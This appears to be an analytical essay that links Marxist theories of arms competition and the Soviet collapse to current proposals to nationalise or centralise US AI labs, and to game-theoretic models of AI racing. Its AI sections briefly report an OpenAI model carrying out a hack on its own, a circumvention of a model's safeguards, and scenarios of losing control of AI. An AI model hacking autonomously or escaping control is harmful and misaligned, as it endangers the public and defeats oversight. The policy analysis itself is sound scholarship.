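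Kidron began with Marx's theory that the rate of profit tends to fall. In this theory, profit comes from labour, so if firms keep adding machinery faster than workers, each pound of capital earns less. Spending on weapons interrupts this process because firms don't use weapons to make other goods and workers don't consume them. Kidron estimated that military spending since about 1950 had absorbed roughly half of the surplus that British firms could otherwise have invested. It also kept people in work.

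Suppose firms own capital worth £100 million and make £20 million a year in profit, which cannot grow because there are no more workers to hire. If they reinvest all of it for five years, their capital doubles and the rate of profit falls from 20 to 10 per cent. If the government instead takes half the profit each year to buy arms, capital reaches only £150 million and the rate falls to 13.3 per cent.

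But that is the rate before tax. Firms keep half of it, or 6.7 per cent, which is less than they would have earned with no arms budget. David Yaffe, one of Kidron's Marxist critics, objected that draining off profit makes the decline worse. The argument about employment is stronger, but any large public spending would have the same effect. Choonara rejects the common charge that Kidron was therefore only repeating Keynes, though he concedes that some of Kidron's wording could give that impression.

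Arms spending could steady Western economies and still drain the Soviet one. A Western government that orders tanks in a slump employs idle workers and steel, but Soviet planners had few idle workers and never enough steel, so every tank left less for tractors and refrigerators. Harrison describes Soviet consumption as what was left after the state had provided for investment and the armed forces.

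Harman extended the theory to explain why the burden of arms spending hurt some countries more than others. West Germany and Japan sold to the booming world market while spending little on arms, so they could invest more than the United States and the Soviet Union did. On this account, arms spending burdens the country that does it and benefits all the others, so that country has good reason to cut its spending if its rival will do the same.

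The evidence for Kidron's theory is mixed. Choonara cites a study of the major economies by Elveren and Hsu, which found that military spending raised profits before the 1980s but not afterwards. Harrison, reviewing research on market economies, finds no consistent link between military spending and growth. Kidron wrote that an end to "defence" would end the boom and capitalism with it. The American defence burden fell from about 14 per cent in 1953 to about 3 per cent in the late 1990s, but the economy was then in the middle of a long expansion. Kidron had turned against the theory by 1977.

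### Apartments, troop cuts and treaties

Soviet living standards rose considerably after Stalin's death in 1953, although Cliff thought competition forced the state to put heavy industry first. The government began a huge housing programme in the late 1950s, and families gradually moved out of shared flats and barracks. By the 1970s many had televisions and refrigerators. Pensions improved, and there were no more famines after 1946–47. During the same decades the country caught up with the United States in nuclear weapons.

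Growth made this possible, but the rulers also had a political reason for it. Stalin's successors gave up mass terror, so they had to buy some of the loyalty he had enforced. Pressure from their own population therefore competed with pressure from abroad.

Khrushchev reduced the armed forces from about 5.8 million men in 1955 to about 3.6 million in 1960, then announced that he would cut another 1.2 million. He argued that nuclear missiles had made large armies unnecessary, and the economy needed the men. He was replacing soldiers with missiles, much as a bootmaker might replace workers with a machine. He suspended the last round of cuts in 1961, during the Berlin crisis.

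Khrushchev also tried public restraint. According to two former Soviet defence officials quoted by Harrison, his government cut its military budget in 1963 to show good will, and the United States made some cuts too. But when the Soviet Union proposed joint cuts of 10 to 15 per cent the next year, the West refused. By then the published Soviet budget had understated military spending for years. The published figure for 1960 was 9.3 billion roubles, but the same officials later put the true figure at 15.3 billion. Rivals had little reason to match Soviet cuts because they could not verify them.

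The 1972 arms agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union met Bukharin's two conditions for a stable cartel, equal strength and assurance against cheating. The two countries' nuclear forces were roughly equal by then, and each could count the other's missile silos by satellite. One agreement was a treaty limiting missile defences, which would have been very expensive and would have provoked the other side to build more missiles. The other froze the number of missile launchers for five years.

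The agreement did not limit the number of warheads on each missile. Both countries fitted their missiles with several, and their arsenals kept growing. The agreement ended competition only in what it limited, much as members of a price cartel often end up competing in advertising or quality.

Soviet leaders also gained less from the improvement in relations than they had hoped. Trachtenberg quotes Henry Kissinger, Richard Nixon's chief foreign policy adviser, telling the French president in May 1973 that he wanted to "gain time, to paralyze the Soviet Union" while America moved closer to China. The next year Kissinger admitted in private that the Soviets were "getting nothing out of détente". Exploiting an agreement in this way weakens the people on the other side who argued for it. Trachtenberg thinks the lack of gains helps explain why Soviet leaders felt they had little to lose when they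 invaded Afghanistan in 1979.

The 1987 treaty went further by requiring both countries to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union gave up 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Gorbachev accepted the unequal numbers partly because the American missiles in West Germany could hit Soviet targets within minutes. He also let American inspectors into Soviet bases, which no earlier Soviet leader would have done.

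In December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 men and 10,000 tanks within two years, whether or not anyone else did the same. This is the hardest case for claim 3, because he made these unilateral cuts while his rivals were richer and more advanced than ever. He could take this risk because the Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear warheads, and nobody was going to invade a country that could destroy its attackers. His predecessors had the same protection but did not think it was enough, so the amount of arms that competition seemed to require depended on who was judging it.

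Those who think competition left little choice can point out that such freedom was expensive, since the Soviet Union had to build its nuclear arsenal first. Gorbachev's cuts also did not save much money immediately. Military spending peaked in 1988–89, according to the former officials.

### Why the Soviet Union collapsed

The American political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth give the strongest explanation based on rivalry. In Trachtenberg's summary, they argue that Soviet economic performance worsened sharply in the mid-1970s, and that by the early 1980s the leaders could see they were losing ground to the West. In their view, the Soviet leaders retreated because competing had become too expensive. The historian Mark Kramer objected that Soviet leaders were already worried about their relative power in 1980, and that Brezhnev and his immediate successors would never have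 done what Gorbachev did.

Brooks and Wohlforth replied that the retreat had begun before Gorbachev, and Politburo records support them. In December 1981 the Polish government was struggling to control Solidarity, an independent trade union with millions of members. Yuri Andropov, then head of the Soviet security police, told his colleagues they would not send troops even if Solidarity took power. He was worried about Western sanctions and said they had to be "concerned above all with our own country". Trachtenberg thinks economic weakness was already restraining Soviet policy in the late 1960s.

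This convincingly explains why Soviet leaders wanted to end the Cold War, but not why their country fell apart, since states have often given up expensive rivalries and survived. Harrison tests the connection between the rivalry and the collapse with a model in which an economy has to provide minimum amounts of consumption, investment and arms. Suppose it produces 100 units and needs 50 for consumption, 30 for investment and 15 for arms, which leaves 5 to spare. If a rival's build-up raises the arms requirement to 22, the economy needs 102 units and can no longer meet all three minimums. Depending on which one it misses, workers stop cooperating, machinery wears out, or the country can no longer deter an attack.

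The model resembles the Soviet predicament, but Harrison finds two faults in it. First, real minimums are rarely so exact. Germany tripled its arms production between 1941 and 1944 and still built new factories despite Allied bombing. Second, the order of events does not fit the model. The Soviet economy began to collapse in 1990, after Gorbachev had decided that the country needed fewer arms, a decision that should have relieved the strain.

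Ellman puts more weight on the reforms. Slow growth, backward technology and the military burden made the system vulnerable and convinced Gorbachev that it needed radical change. But party control and fear of punishment had made the planned economy work, and Gorbachev weakened both before he had a functioning market to replace them. The government lost control of the money supply, and goods vanished from the shops. Harman (1990), in *The Storm Breaks*, quotes a regional party chief whose workers asked what sort of system left them with nothing to wash with. Coal miners struck across the country in the summer of 1989.

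Because Gorbachev had also allowed contested elections and a freer press, people could organise against him. Nationalist movements grew in the republics, including Russia, and at the end of 1991 the leaders of three republics dissolved the union. China had reformed its economy while keeping one-party rule, and its government survived.

Ellman's account fits the dates better than the others. It also allows for the influence of rivalry, because the growing gap with the West was one reason Gorbachev attempted reform. But competition did not require him to loosen political and economic control at the same time.

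Cliff's followers read the same events as a change within capitalism. In *Revolt against capital*, Harman (1990) argued that the crowds in Berlin and Prague thought they were rejecting socialism but were really rejecting "state capital". He argued that the most productive firms now made and sold goods across many countries, and that a closed economy could not keep up. Foreign competition would expose how backward it was if its rulers opened it, but it would stagnate if they kept it closed. In 1989 many officials therefore gave up state ownership and tried to keep their power under private ownership.

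Much of this description is accurate. East European governments had borrowed heavily from Western banks in the 1970s to buy machinery, and then could not sell enough abroad to repay them. These countries therefore faced commercial competition, though Cliff had thought they faced only military competition. Some former managers did become owners. But Harman's argument changes the theory's account of competition. He explains the collapse more by trade, debt and technology than by an arms race, which brings his account closer to Trotsky's warning about cheap goods.

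### What the theories had predicted

Brooks, Wohlforth and Ellman were explaining events that had already happened. The Marxists had committed themselves beforehand.

Trotsky came closest to predicting the outcome. He had said that either the workers would overthrow the bureaucracy or the bureaucracy would bring back capitalism. He was badly wrong about the timing, since he did not expect Stalin's regime to survive the Second World War, and it emerged stronger. Morris, who defends Trotsky's theory, concedes this. Trotsky's prediction was also not very demanding, because it covered the two most obvious outcomes and set no reliable date.

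Cliff was right that growth would stop, but he expected this only after the Soviet Union had caught up with the advanced countries. It stagnated when its output was little more than half of America's and people were queuing for soap. He was completely wrong to believe that a state-owned economy could not return to private ownership.

Harman did better in the 1970s. After Polish workers struck against price rises in June 1976, Harman (1976) wrote in *Poland* that they had disproved the claim, which many on the left still believed, that Eastern Europe was immune from the crises of the world economy. But neither he nor his colleagues foresaw privatisation. Morris notes that in 1980 Binns and Haynes were still arguing that most countries were moving rapidly towards state capitalism, just as Western governments were about to start selling their industries. Budd now treats the Soviet collapse as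 part of that wider change, which is reasonable in hindsight.

Morris also finds a contradiction in Harman's explanation of the slowdown. Harman attributed the slowdown partly to a falling return on investment, which he treated as Marx's falling rate of profit. But Cliff had said that the law of value had no source inside the Soviet Union, and without value there is no rate of profit to fall. Mandel (1990), in *A theory which has not withstood the test of facts*, thought events had refuted Cliff altogether. But the collapse cannot settle claim 4, because people who disagreed about what the Soviet Union had been could still agree on what it was becoming. Brenner, in *The Soviet Union & Eastern Europe, Part I*, considered the Soviet Union a distinct social system but thought it would most likely become capitalist.

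### Could the Soviet Union have stopped competing?

The Soviet Union could probably have quit the arms race and survived, at least from the 1960s, when its nuclear weapons made an invasion very unlikely. No foreign army attacked after Gorbachev's military cuts. Quitting would have been far riskier for a state without nuclear weapons, like the Soviet Union in the 1930s.

Cutting defence spending would not have solved the Soviet Union's economic problems. If the government had cut it from 15 to 5 per cent of output and given the difference to consumers, and if consumption was about half of output, people would have had roughly a fifth more goods. That is a large improvement, but it would have come only once. Managers would still have hoarded materials, and growth would still have slowed. Factories would also have needed years to convert to civilian production, because so many had been designed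 with war in mind.

The Soviet government also depended on its army to control Eastern Europe. Soviet troops had kept communist parties in power in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. When Gorbachev made it clear that he would not use them again, the East European governments fell within months. The Soviet Union could give up military competition and still protect its own territory from invasion, but it would lose its empire.

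The Soviet Union would also have faced competition over living standards, which no treaty could limit. Soviet citizens increasingly knew how people lived in the West, and their rulers had promised to overtake it. Because the government based its right to rule on that promise, failing to keep it could undermine the government even if the West never threatened it.

China shows what might have been possible for the Soviet Union. In 1985 its leaders announced that they would cut their army by a million men, and they let military spending fall as a share of output while they concentrated on growth. The party stayed in power. But China could relax partly because the United States wanted its help against the Soviet Union, and its leaders were opening the economy to foreign trade and investment at the same time. They escaped much of the arms race for a time by entering the commercial competition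 that Stalin's trade monopoly had kept out of the Soviet Union.

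## Proposals to nationalise or centralise AI development

A handful of private American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, make most of the world's strongest AI models, and their closest foreign rivals are Chinese. These companies, or labs, compete much as Ash and Birch did. A new model is very expensive to train and loses most of its value within months, when someone releases a better one.

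Since 2024 a growing number of people have proposed that the American government take control of AI labs. Some want the government to win a race with China. Others object to labs choosing what to build based on profit. Both groups might support the same takeover but would want the government to do very different things afterwards.

### A government project to beat China

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a race. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the United States would have some kind of government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do intellectual work about as well as people. He expected superintelligence, AI much smarter than humans, to follow soon after. He thought it would probably make the whole American arsenal obsolete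 by the early 2030s, and that a lead of a few months might decide a war.

His model was the Manhattan Project, but he did not expect the army to employ the researchers. He thought the labs would work for the government much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. They would merge more or less voluntarily and form a joint venture with the government and the big cloud computing companies. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would spend trillions on chips and power. Once the danger had passed, the companies could go back to developing civilian products.

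Much of the argument concerns theft. A trained model is a file of numbers, called its weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. Aschenbrenner thought no private company could keep its weights from Chinese spies, so an American lead would be worth nothing without government protection. He also did not want a chief executive to command what amounted to a weapon, and he thought competing labs might all rush ahead without solving safety problems, whereas a merged project could "spend some of our lead" on solving them.

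One of his own examples suggests how hard that would be. In it, officials see ambiguous signs that the next system could be dangerous and consider delaying its training for three months. Then they learn that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. Aschenbrenner does not resolve the dilemma. He wanted to offer other countries a share of the benefits if they gave up building superintelligence themselves, but he expected state control to speed up development and wrote that whoever ran the project would have to build AGI "and to build it fast".

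He presented this as a forecast, though he also called the project the only sane option. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI" outright. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) cites that recommendation and claims that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab.

The government might be able to create such a project without buying anything. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) points to the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president compel companies to accept contracts that national defence requires, and control who gets essential materials and services. If the government's project took most of the advanced chips, nobody else could train a leading model.

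### Public ownership against the profit motive

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders want state ownership for almost the opposite reason. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), they observe that people who distrusted corporate AI founded OpenAI and Anthropic, which then became corporate giants themselves. If investors abandon the companies, they want the government to take them over and split each in two. The research side would become something like a national laboratory, answerable to Congress. Public bodies would run the data centres like a water or electricity utility.

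The public laboratories that Schneier and Sanders propose would give up pursuing AGI and try to make AI more useful. Private companies keep training rival models at ever larger scale, partly to impress investors, but a public laboratory could limit training to what the public benefit justified. Schneier and Sanders therefore expect state control mainly to redirect development, but also to reduce training.

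Their article discusses China only as a source of cheap competition. Chinese labs give away models that are a few months behind the best American ones, which is one reason OpenAI and Anthropic may never make a lasting profit. But nationalisation would not remove these competitors. A public laboratory could survive without profits, as a Soviet boot factory did, but its customers could still leave. If it limited its training while Chinese models kept improving, Americans might switch to them. Trotsky's warning about cheap goods applies here, and the United States has no monopoly of foreign trade to protect its laboratories.

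In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. He wants the government to seize the AI companies without waiting for them to fail and without compensating their owners. He made the point about compensation explicit because many readers took an earlier version of the proposal for a bailout. France, by contrast, paid heavily for the industries it nationalised in the 1980s.

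Ackerman bases his case for nationalisation on dangers at home to people's lives, jobs and freedom. He condemns researchers who keep building something they think may kill everyone, so he would presumably welcome a slower pace, but a change of owner would not by itself slow development. He wants to use the Defense Production Act, and a president who used it would have to argue that national defence required the labs. That would add foreign rivals to the justification for the policy, though Ackerman's own case does not depend on them. It would also give the labs to the security state, whose ties with AI companies already worry him.

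### Degrees of control

A government can influence AI labs through procurement, by refusing to buy from labs that reject its terms, or through compulsory orders, such as requiring a lab to supply the military first. It can use licensing to stop labs from releasing new models until an inspector has approved them. It can also buy some of a lab's shares or the whole company.

Owning part of a company does not always give a government more control than regulating it. An inspector can keep a product off the market, while the other shareholders can outvote a government that owns only 5 per cent of the company.

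"Soft nationalisation" usually means that the government gradually gains more control over AI labs while they remain privately owned. The Cairo Review's June 2026 essay *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that this is already happening in the United States. At first the government only asks for reports and tests to learn what the labs are building. It then sets conditions on training and release. Later it moves some models into classified work and decides who gets scarce chips and electricity. The essay predicts outright seizure only if these measures fail or a crisis intervenes, and it argues that control over a model's release matters more than ownership.

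In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer uses "soft" nationalisation differently, to mean government shareholdings and profit-sharing deals. The two meanings are easy to confuse, but a government could have either kind of soft nationalisation without the other.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The first serious clash was over procurement terms. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The contract prohibited using Anthropic's AI model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

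Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) bases its account of the dispute on the court's opinion. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree. Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

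Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), a judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful in August, but an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one on 25 September. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would grant the request. The full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

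The dispute was about how the military could use AI, and neither side asked for slower development, but it shows how a government can put competitive pressure on a lab without owning any of it. The Pentagon did the reverse of nationalising Anthropic when it excluded the company, and it could do so because it had other suppliers. A lab that insists on restrictions risks losing work to a lab that does not, roughly the position of the Staffordshire potters.

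Other parts of the government still wanted Anthropic's models. The Cairo Review essay cites reports from early June that the National Security Agency was using Mythos, then Anthropic's most capable model, to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Anthropic had withheld Mythos from the public because of its hacking abilities. The agency apparently found the model too useful in the rivalry with China to give up.

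### Permission to release a model

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that rejected licensing but invited labs to give the government access to new models for 30 days before release. But in the same period the government had Anthropic restrict access to Fable 5, a public version of Mythos, because officials believed somebody had found a way around its safeguards. Anthropic said the problem was limited and did not justify the restriction. As the Cairo Review essay observes, nobody had settled who had the authority to decide.

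The government has since become more involved, though it still calls the relationship a partnership. In September the White House issued a further order on "super intelligence" and an agreement with the industry. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. A few days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). It has given the leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

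Members of Congress want to put such powers into law. In July, after an OpenAI model carried out a hack on its own, House members proposed a "kill switch" bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would have let the government block unsafe models and would also have overridden state AI laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals as they stood on 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

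| Proposal | Led by | Stage | Who tests models | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Rep. Lori Trahan | Revised bill | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Introduced | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Discussion draft | Government staff inside the companies | Government can limit how fast capabilities grow |

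Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the administration already does. None of the three bills is law, and only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer, Maloy. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again. Trump still opposed regulation in September, and he could veto whatever the next Congress passes.

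Of these plans, the SAFE AI Act is the most direct attempt to slow development. It would let officials limit the growth of a model's capabilities, or the resources used to build it, and require enough human oversight to rule out fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary's power to order emergency halts would start almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

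Like the Factory Act, such a law would protect careful firms from reckless domestic competitors. But Congress has no power over labs in China, so careful firms would still have to compete with them.

### A share of the profits

In June 2026 Trump said he would meet 12 or 15 AI executives to discuss "giving back something to the public", possibly through government stakes in their companies. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026), a hostile commentary, quotes reports that OpenAI then offered the government a 5 per cent stake. That stake would be worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation of $852 billion. The offer had not led to a deal by early July. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the government own half of each large AI company.

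The administration says it wants to share the wealth that AI creates. The talks were not about slowing development or matching China, and a 5 per cent stake would give the government little say over either. But shareholders gain when a company grows, so an AI dividend could give American voters a reason to want American labs to win, which could make it harder to pass legislation to slow development. Bukharin thought colonial profits gave workers in the great powers a similar reason to want their own countries to win.

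### How China steers its labs

China has gone further than the United States in directing its AI companies, although most of the leading ones are private or partly private. The Cairo Review essay calls this "state steering". Officials can require companies to register their models and submit to security reviews, and can decide who gets state computing power and what government bodies buy. State-owned companies are building large computing platforms and drawing private labs into national projects.

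Beijing has so many tools that it seldom needs to own a lab, and seizing one could do harm. The labs depend on talented engineers, commercial customers and contact with researchers abroad. A nationalised lab that lost its best people might fall behind even if the state gave it unlimited chips. According to the essay, formal seizure is likely only in extreme cases, such as a war over Taiwan, an American breakthrough, or an indispensable company's refusal to cooperate. The state wants AI to spread through the whole economy, so it has reason to keep the labs competing, though too much steering could slow them down.

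Budd adds that the Chinese state owns 42.5 per cent of corporate capital and that state-owned enterprises produce about a third of manufacturing output. Private firms must house a Communist Party cell, which influences their strategy and hiring. He sees China as one case of a wider return of state capitalism, in the looser sense that does not require full state ownership.

Budd traces this return to the financial crisis of 2008 and to growing rivalry between the United States and China. He compares it with the years before 1914, when, as Bukharin had argued, closer economic ties between countries made governments more determined to protect their own firms. The United States restricted exports of advanced technology to China and passed a law in 2022 that directed $280 billion to high-tech industries. China set up a $150 billion fund for its chip industry. When the Chinese company DeepSeek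 released a powerful AI model in January 2025, the Trump administration increased its support for American firms.

This fits the plans for a government project well, since Aschenbrenner wanted one largely because of China. It does not explain the proposals by Schneier and Sanders or by Ackerman, or the talks about dividends, which all began with complaints about domestic companies. Rivalry may still determine which of these ideas a government adopts.

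Government control can also intensify the rivalry. According to the Cairo Review essay, some Chinese analysts read the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic as proof that the US government will not let a company's values limit military use. Many American analysts think Chinese labs are already nationalised in all but name. Each country can then justify tighter control by pointing to the other's. The essay recommends an American-led safety body that includes China, but predicts that the race will continue whatever the two governments agree.

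### What a government cannot seize

Thierer opposes every form of nationalisation. He argues that nobody knows which ideas in AI will work, and that competing companies find out by trying many of them. He thinks that if the government owned or directed the labs, officials would choose which ideas to pursue for political reasons. He expects this to slow innovation and make the country less competitive. He prefers broad taxes and general regulations. His argument is much stronger against full ownership than against a 5 per cent stake. It also will not persuade Schneier and Sanders, who want fewer rival training runs.

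A more specific objection to nationalisation is that a lab's most valuable assets are its people. In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic change its terms. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former employee of a leading lab, imagines what would have happened if the government had kept pushing.

At first the government takes an existing model, which is out of date within a few months. It then demands the newest one, but that model refuses some military requests because Anthropic trained it to, so the government forces the company to retrain it. The staff obey, but they stop working late and produce paperwork to protect themselves, and the retraining takes twice as long as usual. Several senior researchers leave. Investors become alarmed, and the company can no longer pay for the computing power it has ordered. The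 government guarantees the company's debts and demands board seats and security clearances in return, which slow the work further. In the end the government controls a company that is no longer among the best, while customers and researchers have moved to competitors, some of them abroad.

The scenario is invented, and jhallard admits that it is simplified. The slow, grudging work is believable, since Soviet workers who could not strike behaved similarly. There is also some evidence that skill belongs to teams and is hard to move. Meta hired leading researchers from its rivals for tens of millions of dollars each and still had not caught up. By jhallard's estimate, American labs were only about seven months ahead of Chinese ones in early 2026, so even a short disruption could erase that lead.

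Still, the story depends on staff objecting to what the government wants. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project willingly because they feared that Germany would build the bomb first, and a project to beat China might keep its researchers in the same way. Schneier and Sanders's proposal would have more trouble keeping researchers, because it would cut their pay to civil service levels and let anyone who disliked that leave. A government may also come to depend less on its staff's goodwill if, as Aschenbrenner expects, AI takes over most of the labs' research. Until then, a government that had taken over the labs would have good reason to keep reminding its researchers of the danger from China.

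## Whether a single national AI project would face less pressure to race

If the American government merged the country's leading AI labs, they would no longer have to race each other, but the merged project would still have rivals in China. Claim 2, that rivalry between states replaces competition at home, would hold if the Chinese rivals could seriously harm the United States by getting ahead. Claim 3 would hold only if those rivals also determined how fast the American project moved.

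Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson conclude that merging the Western AGI projects into one would reduce racing among Western labs, though perhaps not by much, and could either increase or reduce racing with China. Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, published their note, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, in 2024.

### What a merger does to the lead

Suppose the leading American lab could finish a powerful new system in 12 months if it hurried, a second American lab in 13, and a Chinese lab in 18. The leader would like to pause to test the system, but if it pauses for more than a month, the second lab will finish first. If the two American labs merge, the project can pause for up to six months before the Chinese lab overtakes it, five months longer than the leader could alone.

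Other things might change as well. Each of the last four rows of the table starts from the merger and changes one of them.

| What happens | Leader finishes | Nearest rival finishes | Lead |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No merger | month 12 | month 13 | 1 month |
| Merger, nothing else changes | month 12 | month 18 | 6 months |
| Pooled chips speed up the work | month 10 | month 18 | 8 months |
| Bureaucracy slows it down | month 14 | month 18 | 4 months |
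| China merges its own labs | month 12 | month 15 | 3 months |
| Spies steal the finished model | month 12 | month 12 | none |

The months are invented, but Forethought describes all these mechanisms. A merged project could train a model on chips that the labs now divide between them. This might reduce the pressure to race, because a project with a bigger early lead can go slowly later, when its systems become dangerous. But the project would probably be more bureaucratic than a private lab and try fewer ideas than several competing labs. China might merge its own labs in response. It might also try to slow the Americans down, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips.

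The effect on model theft is just as uncertain. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and more help from the government. It would also be a more valuable target, so spies would try harder and might start sooner. If it grew large enough, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate labs had. Hadshar and Davidson think a merger is more likely to keep models from less capable thieves than from China, which has skilled spies and would have the strongest motive.

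A project may also have a lead and be unwilling to use it to slow down. A government that had justified the merger by the need to beat China would find it politically harder to stop for six months, even if it could do so safely.

The merger might also achieve less at home than the table suggests. A law that made both American labs stop at the same time would give them the same six months without a merger. Teams inside a merged project might still race each other. A merger would also remove some of the ways competition improves safety. Labs look for faults in their rivals' models, publish safety research to appear more responsible, and make safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference.

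### How far ahead the American labs are

The gap in the example is close to recent estimates. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that on 3 December the best downloadable Chinese model was about three months behind the best American models on sale. In October the research group Epoch AI estimated that downloadable models, the best of which are Chinese, were six to seven months behind the leading models in hacking ability.

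These estimates are a poor guide to a military lead. They compare publicly available models, but a lab may keep a stronger one to itself, as Anthropic did with Mythos. They also rely on benchmarks, which measure how well a model does on standard sets of test problems. A military lead also depends on how many copies of the model an army can run at once and whether it has built them into its networks, weapons and plans. A lab can also catch up on benchmarks cheaply by training its model on a stronger model's answers, but it then depends on someone else to build the stronger model.

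The two countries seem to be much further apart in chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was probably many years behind in making its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That week the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent was defending these restrictions, so he had a reason to make them look effective. If he is roughly right, a three-month gap between public models could coexist with a much larger gap in what the two armed forces could do with AI. But if the American armed forces were slow to adopt new models, the military gap might be smaller than the benchmarks suggest.

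### A model of racing

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of teams racing to create the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

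A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the hostility between teams. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All *n* teams then choose the same level of safety, *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more than letting a rival win, so the team gains ε*se*/μ. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, for an expected loss of ε/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = μ/(*en*), so the teams choose this level, or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1.

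If every team can see all the others' capabilities, the most capable team always wins. Its safety equals its margin over the second team, Δ, divided by *e*. If *e* is 0.5 and the margin is 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. To catch up, the second team would have to cut its own safety to 0.3, and winning would then be worth 0.3 to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets 0.6 × 0.5, which is also 0.3, so it gains nothing by trying. With a margin of 0.5, the leader could choose complete safety.

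The formulas give these risks of disaster when μ is 1.

| Teams | Hostility (*e*) | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everybody knows every team's capability |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |

The percentages show what makes a race more dangerous, but they are not forecasts. In these cases, more teams and more hostility both raise the risk. So does more information, because a leader who can see a rival close behind takes fewer precautions. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend encouraging teams to merge. They also found that extra teams can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking, because the winner of a large field is then likely to be skilled enough to win without taking risks.

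In the model, every pair of teams has the same hostility, but an American lab probably minds losing to another American lab less than the American government would mind losing to China. Merging labs into national projects may therefore raise hostility while reducing the number of teams. Suppose a race among five labs with a hostility of 0.5 becomes a race between two national projects with a hostility of 1. The risk falls only from 60 to 50 per cent if nobody knows the teams' capabilities, and stays at 67 per cent if everybody knows them.

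### When both sides would rather stop

In the 2013 model, a disaster is never worse than losing to a rival you hate. It can be much worse in the model from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), where two states each choose either to race, with a 15 per cent risk of losing control of the AI, or to pause and be completely safe.

A simplified version shows how the severity of a disaster affects the choice to race. Two equally capable states compete for a prize worth 1, and the loser gets nothing. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely later, which is worth 0.5. If only one races, it wins the prize unless it causes a disaster, which has a 15 per cent chance of happening and does harm *C* to each state. Racing alone is therefore worth 0.85 − 0.15*C*, which is more than 0.5 if *C* is below about 2.3.

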